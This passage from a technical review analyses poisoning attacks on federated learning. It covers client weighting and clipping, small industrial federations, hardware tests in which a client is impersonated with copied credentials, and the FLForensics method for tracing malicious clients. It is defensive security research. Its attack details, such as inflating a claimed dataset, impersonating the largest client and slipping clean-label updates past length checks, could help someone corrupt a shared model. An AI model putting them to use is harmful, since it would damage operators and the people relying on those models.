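| Attackers' average weight over all rounds | 10% | 0.1% |
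| Boost needed to replace the whole model | 5 times | 1,000 times |

The 63% comes from the chance that all 1,000 picks are honest:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

An attacker is thus present in most rounds of the large federation but has almost no weight in the average. In the small federation, the attacker joins only half the rounds, but its update makes up a fifth of the average when it does. It misses five rounds in a row only about 3% of the time, so honest clients rarely have long to undo the effect of its updates.

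The attackers' average weight over all rounds equals their share of the clients, however many the server picks per round. Picking fewer clients only concentrates the attack into fewer rounds. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) simulated 40 clients, four of them malicious, and picked ten per round. About 30% of such rounds have no attacker, and one in 435 has all four, who then hold 40% of the weight.

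Clipping helps much more in the large federation. With Sun and colleagues' clipping limit of 3, one attacker can move the model by at most 0.003 per round when 1,000 clients take part, but by up to 0.6 when five do.

If the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, a client in the large federation that has, or claims to have, 100 times as much data as the others gets a weight of 9.1% instead of 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset, though for a different reason. Training on more mislabelled data makes a poisoned update longer and more harmful. They found the limit highly effective against untargeted data poisoning.

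Malicious clients' share of the total weight is a less reliable guide to whether a targeted attack will succeed. In one of Perifanis and Pavlidis's runs, malicious clients with half the total weight failed to make the model classify circles as donuts. The attacker's share of the data for the targeted class can therefore matter more than its share of all data.

### Small industrial federations

Federations of factories, hospitals or power companies are much closer to the ten-client case. *Federated Forensics* (2026) describes a medical project in which ten institutions trained models that reached 99% of the performance of central training. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* divides its data equally among ten clients and makes 10% to 40% of them malicious. Those percentages would be unrealistic for a phone keyboard, but an attacker who controls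 one site in this federation controls 10% of the clients.

Even in a federation of 100 organisations, one dishonest member is 1% of the clients, ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for phones. If every member takes part in every round, the attacker can send a poisoned update each time. A single site may also have the only examples of a particular machine fault, so no other client's data would counteract the poison.

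Shejwalkar and colleagues consider cross-silo systems safe. They argue that poisoned updates are impractical because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and stay there, or persuade it to break its contract. This is plausible for a bank, but less so for an unattended sensor gateway in a field. They also found that poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy in a simulated federation of 50 organisations. That result may not hold for ten organisations, and overall accuracy does not show whether the model misclassifies the inputs an attacker chooses.

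Clean labels may matter most in these small federations, where staff can check the records. If altered records pass the check, the client trains on them, and that client may have 10% of the weight.

### Tests on physical devices

Experiments in papers on the Internet of Things (IoT) often use no IoT devices. *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT*, for example, ran its experiments on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. The choice of hardware matters little for measuring attack success, because a client that trains on the same data with the same settings should produce nearly the same update on any hardware. Tests on physical devices show more than simulations do about which clients manage to take part in training.

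*Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026) used small computers as stand-ins for drones. One setup had ten Raspberry Pi 4B boards, with a PC as the server. The other had eight Nvidia Jetson modules, one of which was the server. An attacker on the same wireless network forced clients offline while they trained on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds. The attacker did not poison the clients' data in this part of the experiment.

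| Devices | Data | Final accuracy, no attack | Final accuracy, clients forced offline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | IID | 57.00% | 49.80% | 7.20 points |
| Raspberry Pi | Non-IID | 55.38% | 39.63% | 15.75 points |
| Jetson | IID | 73.40% | 71.10% | 2.30 points |
| Jetson | Non-IID | 76.27% | 68.41% | 7.86 points |

Missing clients can cause damage that an operator might attribute to untargeted poisoning, especially with non-IID data. When Sabo and colleagues removed two clients that held much of the data for two classes, final accuracy fell by 3.61 points and the model needed about three more rounds to reach 50%. If a model suddenly does badly on one class, the cause may be the loss of an important client rather than an attack.

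Sabo and colleagues attribute the Jetsons' smaller losses partly to their greater computing power. But the Jetsons also faced a milder attack, which disconnected at most 60% of them, compared with 80% of the Raspberry Pis. Even without an attack, the two groups' accuracy differed by at least 16 points. Faster hardware alone should not raise accuracy after a fixed number of rounds, so this gap suggests that their training settings differed too.

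In the second part, the attacker connected with a copy of a disconnected client's credentials, and the server accepted it as the real client. An attacker in a small federation therefore may not need to corrupt one of its members. In the non-IID Raspberry Pi test, the largest client held 9,671 of the 50,000 images. An impostor replacing that client would get 19% of the weight, compared with about 2% for one replacing the smallest client. Sabo and colleagues suggest that servers require more than one proof of identity.

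Two other projects used similar boards. *Dataset of round-level federated learning and layer-2 blockchain overhead* records ten Raspberry Pi 4 clients training on movement data from wearable sensors and phones, in sessions of over nine hours. It shows that cheap devices can train a sensor classifier for long periods, but it was designed to measure overhead. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* studied targeted and untargeted attacks in which malicious code changes the training program. It had 100 clients but only three Raspberry Pis, and it used the usual clothing images and CIFAR-10. Neither project tested a clean-label attack on real sensor readings.

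### The incident record

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far in their own simulations or on their own test equipment, so none is a confirmed poisoning of a federated system in everyday use. Field evidence is hard to collect because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, the data from real federated systems are proprietary.

A lack of public incidents would be some evidence against frequent, severe untargeted attacks. Users would notice if a keyboard began to suggest nonsense, although the company might blame a software fault or keep the cause private. The same lack of incidents would be very weak evidence about targeted attacks. For a clean-label attack to become a confirmed incident, someone has to notice and report a wrong answer, and the operator has to distinguish it from the model's ordinary mistakes, which number 500 in 10,000 answers for a classifier with 95% accuracy.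 The operator then has to find the client responsible and, if the client still has the altered samples, recognise them even though their labels look right.

Suppose that ten attacks have taken place and that each has an independent chance $q$ of becoming public. The chance that none is public is

$$(1-q)^{10}$$

If $q$ is 50%, as it might be for attacks that ruin a model, this is about 0.1%. If $q$ is 1%, as it might be for attacks that leave accuracy intact, it is about 90%. These values of $q$ are invented, but they illustrate how an empty record could nearly rule out ten conspicuous attacks while barely changing the probability of ten hidden ones.

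### Tracing clients after an error

If someone reports a suspicious error, the server may be able to find the clients behind it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called FLForensics. During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates at regular intervals. After an error is reported, it calculates how much each client's saved updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

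Let $x$ be the misclassified input and $y$ the wrong answer that the model gave. Client $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega_i} \alpha_t \, \langle \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t),\, \Delta_i^t \rangle$$

where $\Omega_i$ is the set of saved rounds in which the client took part, $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate, $\ell$ is the loss and $\Delta_i^t$ is the client's update. A positive score means that the client's updates lowered the loss on the wrong answer, making the model more likely to give it.

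If the server used this score alone, it would wrongly flag some honest clients. For example, if the model misclassified a car as a bird, an honest client with many bird pictures may also have a high score, because its updates make the model more likely to label any image "bird". The server therefore calculates a second score with the same label but a random image.

| Client | Score on the misclassified image | Score on a random image |
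|---|---|---|
| Malicious | High | Low |
| Honest, with many birds | High | High |
| Honest, with few birds | Low | Low |

The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores. It flags a group as suspected attackers if its first score is positive and its second is low relative to the first.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one set of tweets, usually with 20 of 100 clients malicious. In the main tests, which covered three dirty-label attacks, it classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients as malicious. FLDetector, which looks for malicious clients during training, classified between 0% and 96% of clients correctly. At 0%, it flagged every honest client and missed every malicious one.

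Tracing also allows a partial repair of the model. In one test, Jia and colleagues removed the clients that tracing had flagged and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%.

Jia and colleagues also ran one clean-label test, in which cat pictures were altered to have features similar to those of dogs. The method found all 20 malicious clients but also flagged five of the 80 honest ones, for an accuracy of 95%. This is encouraging because the method doesn't need access to the labels. But if only one client in 100 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, the server would flag about six honest clients along with the malicious one. They did not test malicious shares below 10% because they considered the attacks ineffective at that level.

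The saved data took up 3 to 22 gigabytes. For CIFAR-10, 150 saved rounds with 100 clients needed 15.2 gigabytes, or about one megabyte per update. With ten saved rounds, the method was still 97% accurate in a test where every client took part in every round.

This would be practical for a federation of ten factories, but tracing is much harder in the million-client example. Saving 150 rounds of 1,000 updates would take about 150 gigabytes for the same small model, and 15 terabytes for a model with 100-megabyte updates. Each malicious client would have only about a 14% chance of being sampled at least once in those rounds ($1 - 0.999^{150}$), so the server would have no saved updates from most of them.

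Tracing also has to start from an error that the attack caused. Jia and colleagues adapted the method to recognise such errors, and it correctly classified 96% of 50 errors caused by an attack and 98% of 50 ordinary ones. At those rates, if one reported error in 1,000 came from an attack, the server would raise about 20 false alarms for every error an attack had caused. The method doesn't work for untargeted attacks, because the attacker isn't trying to get any particular input misclassified.

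An attacker might also try to manipulate the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) examines the related problem of measuring how much each client contributed to a model. With one malicious client among ten, the attack shifted the contribution shares assigned to the clients. Jia and colleagues leave open whether someone could craft a misclassified input to mislead their method, perhaps to get an honest competitor excluded.

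Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server cannot trace them in this way. Saving updates without it creates a privacy risk, because anyone who later breaks into the server could try to reconstruct clients' data. *FedAttr* (2026) seeks a compromise between privacy and tracing in the training of language models. Its server receives only sums over sufficiently large groups of clients and uses them to try to identify which clients trained on watermarked documents without permission. Watermarks are easier to trace than an unknown poison because the investigator knows what to look for.

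*VeilFL* (2026) describes a method that lets two independent servers verify an update's length without seeing its contents. This check would stop boosted updates but not a clean-label update of normal length. If clients are also anonymous, the service cannot tell whether several rejected updates came from one client that keeps trying or from different clients that each made one mistake.
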